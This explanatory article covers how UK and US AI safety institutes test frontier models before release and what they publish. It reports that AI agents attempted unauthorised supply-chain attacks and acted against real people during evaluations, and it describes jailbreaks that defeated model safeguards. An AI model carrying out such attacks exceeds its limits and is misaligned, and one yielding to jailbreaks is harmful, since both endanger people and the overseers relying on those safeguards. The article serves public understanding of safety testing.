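# Publishing government AI safety institutes' pre-deployment test results on frontier models

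## How governments test AI models before release

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Since 2024, the institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States have tested some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, before developers released them publicly. In these pre-deployment tests, staff look mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as skill at hacking or laboratory biology, and for ways around the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The two institutes jointly published findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the American institute from publishing its assessments, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy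 news site Transformer.

The British and US governments both announced their institutes in November 2023. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the abbreviation UK AISI covers both names. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing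 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and that its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's.

### The steps of a test

UK AISI does much of the work before it has the model. According to its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it designs and reviews its evaluations in advance. Staff also draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and add the results later. UK AISI likens this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a method before they see the data. It prepares early because a release may be imminent by the time testers get access.

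The developer then grants access to the model. Testers learn little about what a model knows about pathogens if it refuses every question about them. UK AISI therefore wants both the version due for release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. To keep developers' information confidential, UK AISI uses one code name for each main company and another for each exercise, and it limits access to staff on named lists. It also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, since a company that had the questions could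 train a model on them.

The technical report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives the clearest public account of the next steps. Staff first ran trial versions of their evaluations on a "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back. They adjusted the prompts and software environments, then ran the full set of evaluations. Keeping the two sets of tasks separate helps prevent testers from overestimating the model by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score. After the full run, staff reviewed the results, corrected a small number of bugs in the test tasks, and wrote the report.

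Some tests are sets of questions, and another AI model usually grades the answers. In others, the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testing software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, which the software runs in a sealed virtual environment. The software adds the result to the next prompt, and the loop repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. Human specialists also probe the model directly, and machine-learning experts try to write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

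How thoroughly testers can examine a model depends on how much time they have. UK AISI's October 2024 plan had three tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results were worrying, staff would spend another week or two on manual testing. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of expert probing and perhaps studies with human volunteers. UK AISI called this an ideal end state, so the plan doesn't show how long any particular test lasted. US AISI and UK AISI said only that they had a "limited period" with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they expected real users to find techniques that they had missed. A successful jailbreak still shows that the safeguards can fail, but a low score on a hacking task may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

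Last, the institutes share their findings with the developer. US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and they did the same with OpenAI before the release of o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The public report on Sonnet came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model, so outsiders could use it to judge Anthropic's decision to release the model but not to influence it. The two institutes also warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any model was safe or appropriate to release.

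### What the agreements commit anyone to

Pre-release testing by governments depends on consent. UK AISI recalled in May 2024 that eleven countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to its published summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They would share information in accordance with national laws "and contracts". The reference to contracts leaves room for a company's contract with one institute to limit what that institute shares with the other.

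A few months later, on 29 August 2024, the United States announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which US AISI would get its own access to major new models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, US AISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

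On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. NIST added that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It also said the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The Commerce Department later removed the section on the new agreements from its website.

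The public knows very little about the American terms on confidentiality and publication. NIST mentioned neither subject in its 2024 and 2026 announcements, so it is unclear whether a developer may review a report before it is published, ask for cuts or veto it. The White House finalised a wider voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that September. When a nonprofit sued under the Freedom of Information Act, officials declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

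The UK is only slightly more open. Google DeepMind (2025) said its December 2025 agreement with UK AISI included access to its proprietary models and "joint reports and publications", but the agreement was about research, so these may not include pre-release test results. Whether UK AISI had access to a model at all can also be confidential. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

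Neither institute can block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. In 2026 the US Commerce Department did block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, using export controls, but Transformer found that CAISI, which is part of that department, had only a peripheral role in the decision. An institute's influence therefore depends heavily on who hears its findings and who describes them.

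### The routes a finding can take

The most direct route is private feedback to the developer. Institute staff write it, and the company decides what to change and how much to tell anyone else. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post on security improvements they had made after work by CAISI and UK AISI. NIST (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both pointed readers to those posts. In that case, the companies' own accounts were the public's main source on what government testers had achieved.

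Governments also share findings internally and with each other. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who focus on AI and national security, and evaluators from across government may join its tests. UK AISI was intended from the start to keep DSIT's Central AI Risk Function informed. In a June 2024 statement quoted by MeriTalk, Anthropic said UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with US AISI under the memorandum. Officials control the wording of such briefings, and the public cannot read them.

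A third possibility is a passage in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The developer writes this passage itself. The *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, for example, presented the joint testing of the upgraded Sonnet as part of Anthropic's effort to work with external experts. Such passages can be informative. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI, and took this as a sign that the British testers were better at the job. They may be, but CAISI may also have reported its findings through classified channels, or the companies may have left them out, and readers can't tell which from the cards.

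When an institute publishes its own report on a named model, its staff choose the wording, within any limits set by the access agreement or their government. The institutes published their joint 2024 reports this way. UK AISI has continued to do so, with reports in 2026 on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which appear in its *Updates on AISI's work*.

An institute can instead summarise results across several models without naming them. This lets it control the text and avoid publicly judging individual companies, but readers learn less about any product they might use. UK AISI did this with the first results it published.

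### UK AISI's publication policy before the joint reports

In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT argued that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. But it promised only that the institute would "appropriately share" its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, and it let the institute decide what was appropriate.

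UK AISI set out a firmer policy in February 2024, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also described itself as a "secondary check" on developers, neither a regulator nor responsible for their release decisions. Under this policy, if UK AISI published nothing about a model, the public could not tell whether it had not tested the model, had found nothing of note, or had found something too sensitive to publish.

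UK AISI published its first results in May 2024. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Computer Weekly (*UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*) that this was the first time the institute had been able to share details of its evaluations with the public. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five language models from major labs, all already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. By October, UK AISI was giving the number as four. The testers asked the models more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions, and several models answered about as well as people with doctoral training. The models could handle hacking challenges for high-school students but struggled with those for undergraduates.

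The safeguards did worse. The testers attacked four of the five models with fairly simple jailbreaks, and in five attempts at each harmful question, all four complied at least once on almost every question. The Green model complied with up to 28% of the private harmful questions even without an attack. UK AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but a school or business using Green had no way to know from the post that these results applied to its model. The post did not explain why the models were anonymous.

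UK AISI was also testing unreleased models by February 2024, and by October it reported "several" such tests. It was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security, which was a harder problem than deciding what to tell the public. Its list of publications for those months includes progress reports, software tools and essays on method. The first entry on a named model is the joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 19 November 2024.

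## What the two joint reports of 2024 disclosed and withheld

The institutes published each evaluation as a short summary and a technical report, which ran to 47 pages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34 for o1. Each result comes from one institute's own tests. The institutes also ran the same tests on several reference models that were already available. If a new model did no better than these, its release probably added little to what a criminal could already do. For Sonnet, the reference models were the earlier June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early release of o1.

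### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The published biology results come from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. US AISI used 1,166 of the questions, in five categories, and compared the model with PhD-level experts. The experts could use software for two of the categories, so US AISI gave the model a programming tool with bioinformatics packages for those. With it, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading tables from research papers and did much worse on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and cloning (planning how to cut and join pieces of DNA). US AISI did not test what the model knew about biological weapons, so these scores are only indirect evidence about that danger.

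To test hacking ability, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. US AISI took 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection drawn from professional-level competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5%, and the best reference model solved 35%.

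UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 written privately, and had experts rate the skill each required. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 challenges at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with no security training, and the earlier Sonnet solved 82%. At "apprentice" level, meaning one to three years of professional experience, the upgraded model solved five of 14 challenges (36%) and the earlier one solved four (29%). No model solved any of the three harder challenges. Staff then gave hints on some of the failed challenges. In one, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses it needed, but even with help it showed no sign of being able to exploit the third. The model did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones. That could mean it had seen some public ones in training, though UK AISI thought the comparison too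 uncertain to tell.

The software tests measured whether a model could help build other AI systems. US AISI used nine machine-learning tasks, such as training a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best reference model (46% in the report's detailed table). The standard errors were about 7 and 5 points, and US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the earlier Sonnet. In UK AISI's tests, the upgraded model scored 66% on software engineering, against 64%, and 47% on general reasoning, against 35%. UK AISI warned that it might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

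The safeguard results were much less ambiguous. US AISI sent the model harmful requests from a public collection covering cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. An AI grader scored the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks US AISI tried, at least half scored 4 or 5. UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had built for the earlier Sonnet. Under that jailbreak, the upgraded model complied with 78% of harmful requests from the same collection in a single try, and with 98% at least once in five tries.

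US AISI and UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that earlier research had found the same for other companies' models. UK AISI's figures mostly measure whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. But the jailbreak barely changed the model's score on a hard science test (60.6% without it, 60.1% with it), so it probably didn't make the answers much worse. US AISI calibrated its grader on only 50 hand-scored answers. Neither institute tested defences outside the model, such as suspending the accounts of people who misuse it.

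### What a gap of one task means

The short summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports Cybench scores of 32.5% for the new model and 35% for the model it was compared with. It gives no error margins for these scores, though it notes in general that small differences may not be meaningful. A casual reader could conclude that the new model was slightly worse at hacking, but it solved only one fewer of the 40 challenges, 13 rather than 14.

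The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the testers had drawn 40 other challenges of the same kind. For challenges that are either solved or not, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of challenges. For the upgraded Sonnet, this is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 0.074. Its score is therefore 32.5%, give or take about 7 points, and the gap to the best reference model is 2.5 points.

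This calculation is a little too pessimistic for comparing models, because they all attempted the same 40 challenges and a hard set would have lowered every score. According to the technical report's challenge-by-challenge results, the two reference models that scored 35% beat the upgraded Sonnet only because each solved one challenge beyond the 13 it solved, and did so in just one of ten attempts. When US AISI ran the same 40 challenges again for the o1 report, the upgraded Sonnet scored 35% and the earlier Sonnet 32.5%, reversing their order.

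Readers can fairly conclude that the upgraded Sonnet was about as good at these challenges as models already on the market. All fell well short of the best human teams, since no model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it longer than 75 minutes. Readers can't rank the models from these scores or infer much about hacking that doesn't resemble a competition.

### OpenAI's o1

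The o1 evaluation covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. It did not test safeguards, and US AISI and UK AISI did not explain why. They did disclose that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, so a jailbreak test would have revealed little about the model people were going to use.

That version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors and reran the full set of tests, but they warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. METR, a nonprofit that tested another early version, had similar trouble. It estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, according to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024). The low scores for o1 are therefore weak evidence that it lacked the abilities tested.

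The main scores from both evaluations are below. "Best other" means the best reference model in the same evaluation. For o1, the reference models included the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert hacking challenges (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice hacking challenges (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
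| Machine-learning improvement (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable. On the machine-learning tasks, the upgraded Sonnet's score fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, and the earlier Sonnet's from 46% to 30%. The models hadn't changed, but US AISI had changed the limits on messages and running time. The technical report also shows signs of haste. It gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in one place and 36% in another, and the institutes used 36% in their public summary.

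Only o1's 45% on the public hacking challenges stood out. The standard errors were about 8 points, so its range overlaps with that of the reference model that scored 35%. But o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. This is better evidence of a real advantage than the two percentages, although it rests on a few challenges. In their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, US AISI and UK AISI judged o1 to be largely on a par with the reference models except in cryptography. They also reported that experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had helped with the American hacking tests.

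In biology, o1 seemed to match the human experts at reading tables and to trail them in the other four categories. When US AISI took the model's most frequent answer over 20 attempts, o1 reached expert level on the cloning questions, though there were only 33 of them. When US AISI removed the multiple-choice options from 200 sequence questions, o1 generally did worse, which suggests that the options had been helping it. Many of the wrong answers were off by one. US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how these results translated into real-world risk.

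### What the institutes left out

UK AISI tested both models in biology but published none of those results. Both reports say so but give no reason. This was the most serious gap, because the American questions tested ordinary research skills, and UK AISI's work may have come closer to testing dangerous ones.

UK AISI also kept its 32 private hacking challenges secret, apart from short descriptions of a few examples. Outsiders could check US AISI's scores at least roughly by running the public benchmarks on the released models, but they could not check UK AISI's results on the private challenges. For the jailbreaks, the institutes replaced names with labels such as "Attack 1A". They disclosed more about their grading methods. US AISI printed the full instructions for its AI grader and a chart of how often the grader agreed with staff.

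Both reports also leave out how many days the testers had, what they told the developer before release, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Without that information, outsiders could not judge whether the tests had made either model safer.

The institutes also did not judge whether either model was safe to release, and they gave several reasons in the disclaimer at the front of each report. They had tested a few narrow domains with methods that were still changing, and the version they tested could differ from the public one. They added that the size and likelihood of a risk depend on factors they had not examined. For instance, a model's score on hacking challenges doesn't show how many criminals would use it or how well their targets could defend themselves. No one could therefore cite the reports as government approval of Anthropic's Sonnet or as a finding that it was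 too dangerous to sell. The institutes set no score at which they would have called a model dangerous.

### What the developers had published

The joint report on the upgraded Sonnet appeared 28 days after the model's release, and the one on o1 appeared 13 days after release. Until then, the public had to rely on the developers' own documents. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for Sonnet mentioned the joint tests twice but gave none of their results. It reported that in Anthropic's own tests the model correctly refused 89.2% of a set of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the earlier version. Anthropic also judged that the model did not need "ASL-3" safeguards, the stricter protections that its policy requires for more dangerous models. The joint report doesn't contradict that judgment, which concerned the model's abilities rather than the strength of its refusals. But for four weeks, Anthropic's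 customers did not know that both institutes had got past those refusals with known methods.

OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests of o1 in one sentence of its system card, adding that they were "not included in this report". The card did include findings from METR and from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, so OpenAI had no general rule against outside results.

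OpenAI and US AISI got different results when they compared the hacking abilities of o1 and o1-preview. OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low and found that o1 solved 13% of its professional-level challenges, compared with 16% for o1-preview. US AISI found that o1 did better, solving 45% of its challenges to o1-preview's 35%. Both findings could be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI chose challenges that required more than a textbook attack, and it allowed 60 rounds of tool use where US AISI allowed 100 messages. A reader needs both documents to see how much the result depends on the choice of challenges.

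OpenAI disclosed more about biological weapons than the governments did. It rated o1's chemical and biological risk as medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that o1 could not enable non-experts to reproduce one, since they would lack the laboratory skills. The joint report contains no finding on that question.

### How people received the reports

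MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), a news item published on the same day as the Sonnet report, pointed out that the report included American biology results but no British ones.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drew a much stronger conclusion from the Sonnet report, which found that the model could match or beat experts on DNA and protein sequences and that public jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. The Center called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination" and argued that in any other industry, a key product that failed safety tests like these would face a recall. It wanted Congress, at a minimum, to formally authorise US AISI.

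The safeguards half of this argument is sound. US AISI's harmful requests included some about chemical and biological weapons, and the jailbreaks drew helpful answers in that category too. The biology half goes further than the evidence. The model beat the experts in one of five categories, slightly and only with extra software, and it was well behind them in three. Interpreting sequences is also very different from making a pathogen. The recall comparison would hold only if the model had failed a safety standard, and the institutes had set none. UK AISI's unpublished findings might have strengthened or weakened the group's case.

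Criticism of the o1 testing began before the institutes had published their results. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had consulted both institutes but left their evaluations out of the system card. His main complaint was that OpenAI had run its own safety tests on a different version from the one it released. OpenAI had described the model in its main risk tests as "near-final". The week after the release, a LessWrong post, *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, took up the same complaint and quoted an OpenAI engineer who blamed the pace of progress. The joint report of 18 December did not resolve the complaint, because the institutes had also tested an earlier version and made no claims about any other.

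## Who has decided what is published since 2024

Since the o1 report of December 2024, neither institute appears to have published another pre-deployment report on a named American model that covers several kinds of risk, as both 2024 reports did. UK AISI's list of posts runs to late October 2026, and only the titles on o1 and the upgraded Sonnet describe a pre-deployment evaluation. CAISI's known reports from 2025 onwards all assess Chinese models. Both institutes kept testing American models, but the public has seen only narrower accounts of those tests, often from the developers, or none at all.

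UK AISI came closest to a third such report in November 2025, when it posted the results of alignment tests on three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Alignment tests look for signs that a model will act against the intentions of the people it works for. The institute's 2026 assessments of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 covered only hacking. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on.

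| Published | By | Model | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek models | Shortcomings and security risks |
| After its November 2025 release | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, software, science, mathematics |
| November 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 | Alignment |
| Spring 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking |
| Spring 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Hacking |
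| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability compared with American models |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Hacking |
| September 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in simulations |

UK AISI also published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The report used two years of evaluations to describe where AI development was heading, which is more useful to a minister planning a budget than to a hospital choosing a model.

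UK AISI has also published findings that were awkward for itself. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test took sustained action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident and in October posted an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. This is fairly good evidence that UK AISI can publish unflattering results about a company whose cooperation it needs. How it chooses which models get their own post is less clear.

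CAISI had more freedom to publish results on Chinese models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could test them without a confidential agreement. The findings also suited an administration that wanted to compare the two countries. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but that it trailed the leading American models and improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1.

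### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not say how many it had published. Five reports published by then can be traced (the two joint reports of 2024 and the three on Chinese models), which would be about one in eight evaluations.

Even this count may be too high. CAISI gave its total for "such evaluations" immediately after describing what its agreements with developers allowed. Taken literally, the total excludes the Chinese models, which leaves two published reports out of more than 40 evaluations. If it also excludes tests from before CAISI changed its name in 2025, there are no published reports.

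CAISI didn't define what counts as one evaluation. The Sonnet report covered four subjects and the o1 report three, so if CAISI counts each subject separately, those two reports account for seven evaluations. The published share is well below half by any plausible count, but the exact ratio means little.

No known term of the agreements required CAISI to publish more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, said the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The briefing quotes the government's public announcement of those agreements, so its author may not have seen the confidential texts. But its description is consistent with the record. US AISI published its findings on two models in 2024 because it and its partners chose to, and it could stop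 without breaking any known commitment.

### When the developer tells the story

For some models, the developer's system card is the main public account of a government test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for example, includes the UK AISI findings that Transformer noted. UK AISI has published posts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but none with GPT-5.6 in the title. Readers therefore know that British testers found weaknesses, but they can't check OpenAI's selection or wording of the findings against a report by the testers themselves.

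Mythos is a slightly better case, because both UK AISI and Anthropic have published something. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had continued to improve at capture-the-flag challenges and had improved significantly at multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Its report mostly covers different ground from Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. The report is about how well a model can attack computer systems, while the card is about vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. They also don't cover exactly the same models. The institutes' 2024 Sonnet report included both hacking scores and jailbreak results, with the number of attempts behind each.

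CAISI's work is even less visible, because neither card credits it with finding any vulnerabilities. Until June 2026, CAISI could have published its own account of that work.

### From a deleted web page to a halt

The Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within a week of publishing it. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on 11 May, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters' questions. CAISI staff were told to take the page down but did not know why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The page contained no test results, and nothing suggests that its removal ended the agreements.

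The Next Web described a fight between three groups in the administration. The Commerce Department wanted testing to stay under civilian control, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do it, and a third group opposed almost any regulation. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an executive order whose draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate.

The order he did sign on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, gave it none. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies would also set the ability threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would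 decide which models qualify. Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, before giving it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using this process as a mandatory licence.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that CAISI's parent department has only a consultative role in the classified tests. The order does not forbid CAISI or anyone else to publish test results. The classified tests cover only hacking, so the order provides no basis for withholding results on, for example, biology. It directs the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention the public.

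The Wall Street Journal reported the halt a week later, on 9 June. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Journal that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. The Journal said one of the officials was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It also reported that the directive came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

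That concern about misuse is the closest thing to a stated reason, and no official gave it on the record. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not confirm or explain the directive, telling the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

The Journal's sources also said that some officials believed the order was assigning a new group work that CAISI already did. Gizmodo framed the whole episode as a fight over who reviews the models. Officials may have both worried that publishing the results would help people carry out cyberattacks and wanted their own office to control the tests.

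If the halt was meant to last only until the agencies had carried out the order, it should have been short. The deadline for the testing process was 1 August, and on 3 August a White House official said the tests were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). But three months later, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

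On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center wrote that another company had apparently told officials about a loophole in the models' restrictions. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. If CAISI had published even a short summary of its findings, outsiders could have judged whether the loophole justified the suspension.

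CAISI was not known to have published a report on a named American model in the 18 months before the halt, so the halt mainly removed the possibility that CAISI would resume publishing such reports. The decision on whether to publish now reportedly lay with the White House.

### The Kimi K3 exception

On 23 July, six weeks after the reported halt, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026), which they updated on 12 August. Moonshot AI had made the model available on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, so the assessment came out before anyone could download the weights.

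The assessment covers only hacking. One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each known flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

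In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

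Officials let CAISI publish this substantive finding about a model that criminals would soon be able to download. So concern about misuse did not block all publication of hacking results. The institutes also released some results on American models, including averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and a chart of how American models' hacking ability had grown over time. They reported that the strongest closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, had completed the simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The written text names none of these models. The institutes had tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do.

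Several explanations could reconcile the assessment with the halt. The directive may have applied only to models that American developers share in confidence. Officials may have made an exception for a report that showed a Chinese model trailing American ones, or for work that the British could have published anyway. UK AISI was already planning to test Kimi K3 itself once the weights were public. No one in government has said which explanation is correct. The description of CAISI in November as having stopped publishing is therefore a little too broad, unless it refers only to the period after the August update.

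UK AISI kept publishing. In September it released its findings on GPT-6 Astra, an American model, after CAISI had reportedly lost permission to publish its own. UK AISI's was the only public assessment of the model from a government.

### What Congress and the courts have obtained

The first known challenge from Congress came from the president's own party. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, in a letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His office announced the letter more bluntly, under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

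Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. He cited two CAISI reports, both on DeepSeek, and no published test of an American model. He learned of the halt from the Journal's story, so his letter is not independent confirmation of it.

Budd also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, but the wording is less clear. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a sentence about both the threshold for covered models and the sharing of assessments. The phrase more naturally refers to deciding which models are covered, which leaves open who decides what outsiders may see.

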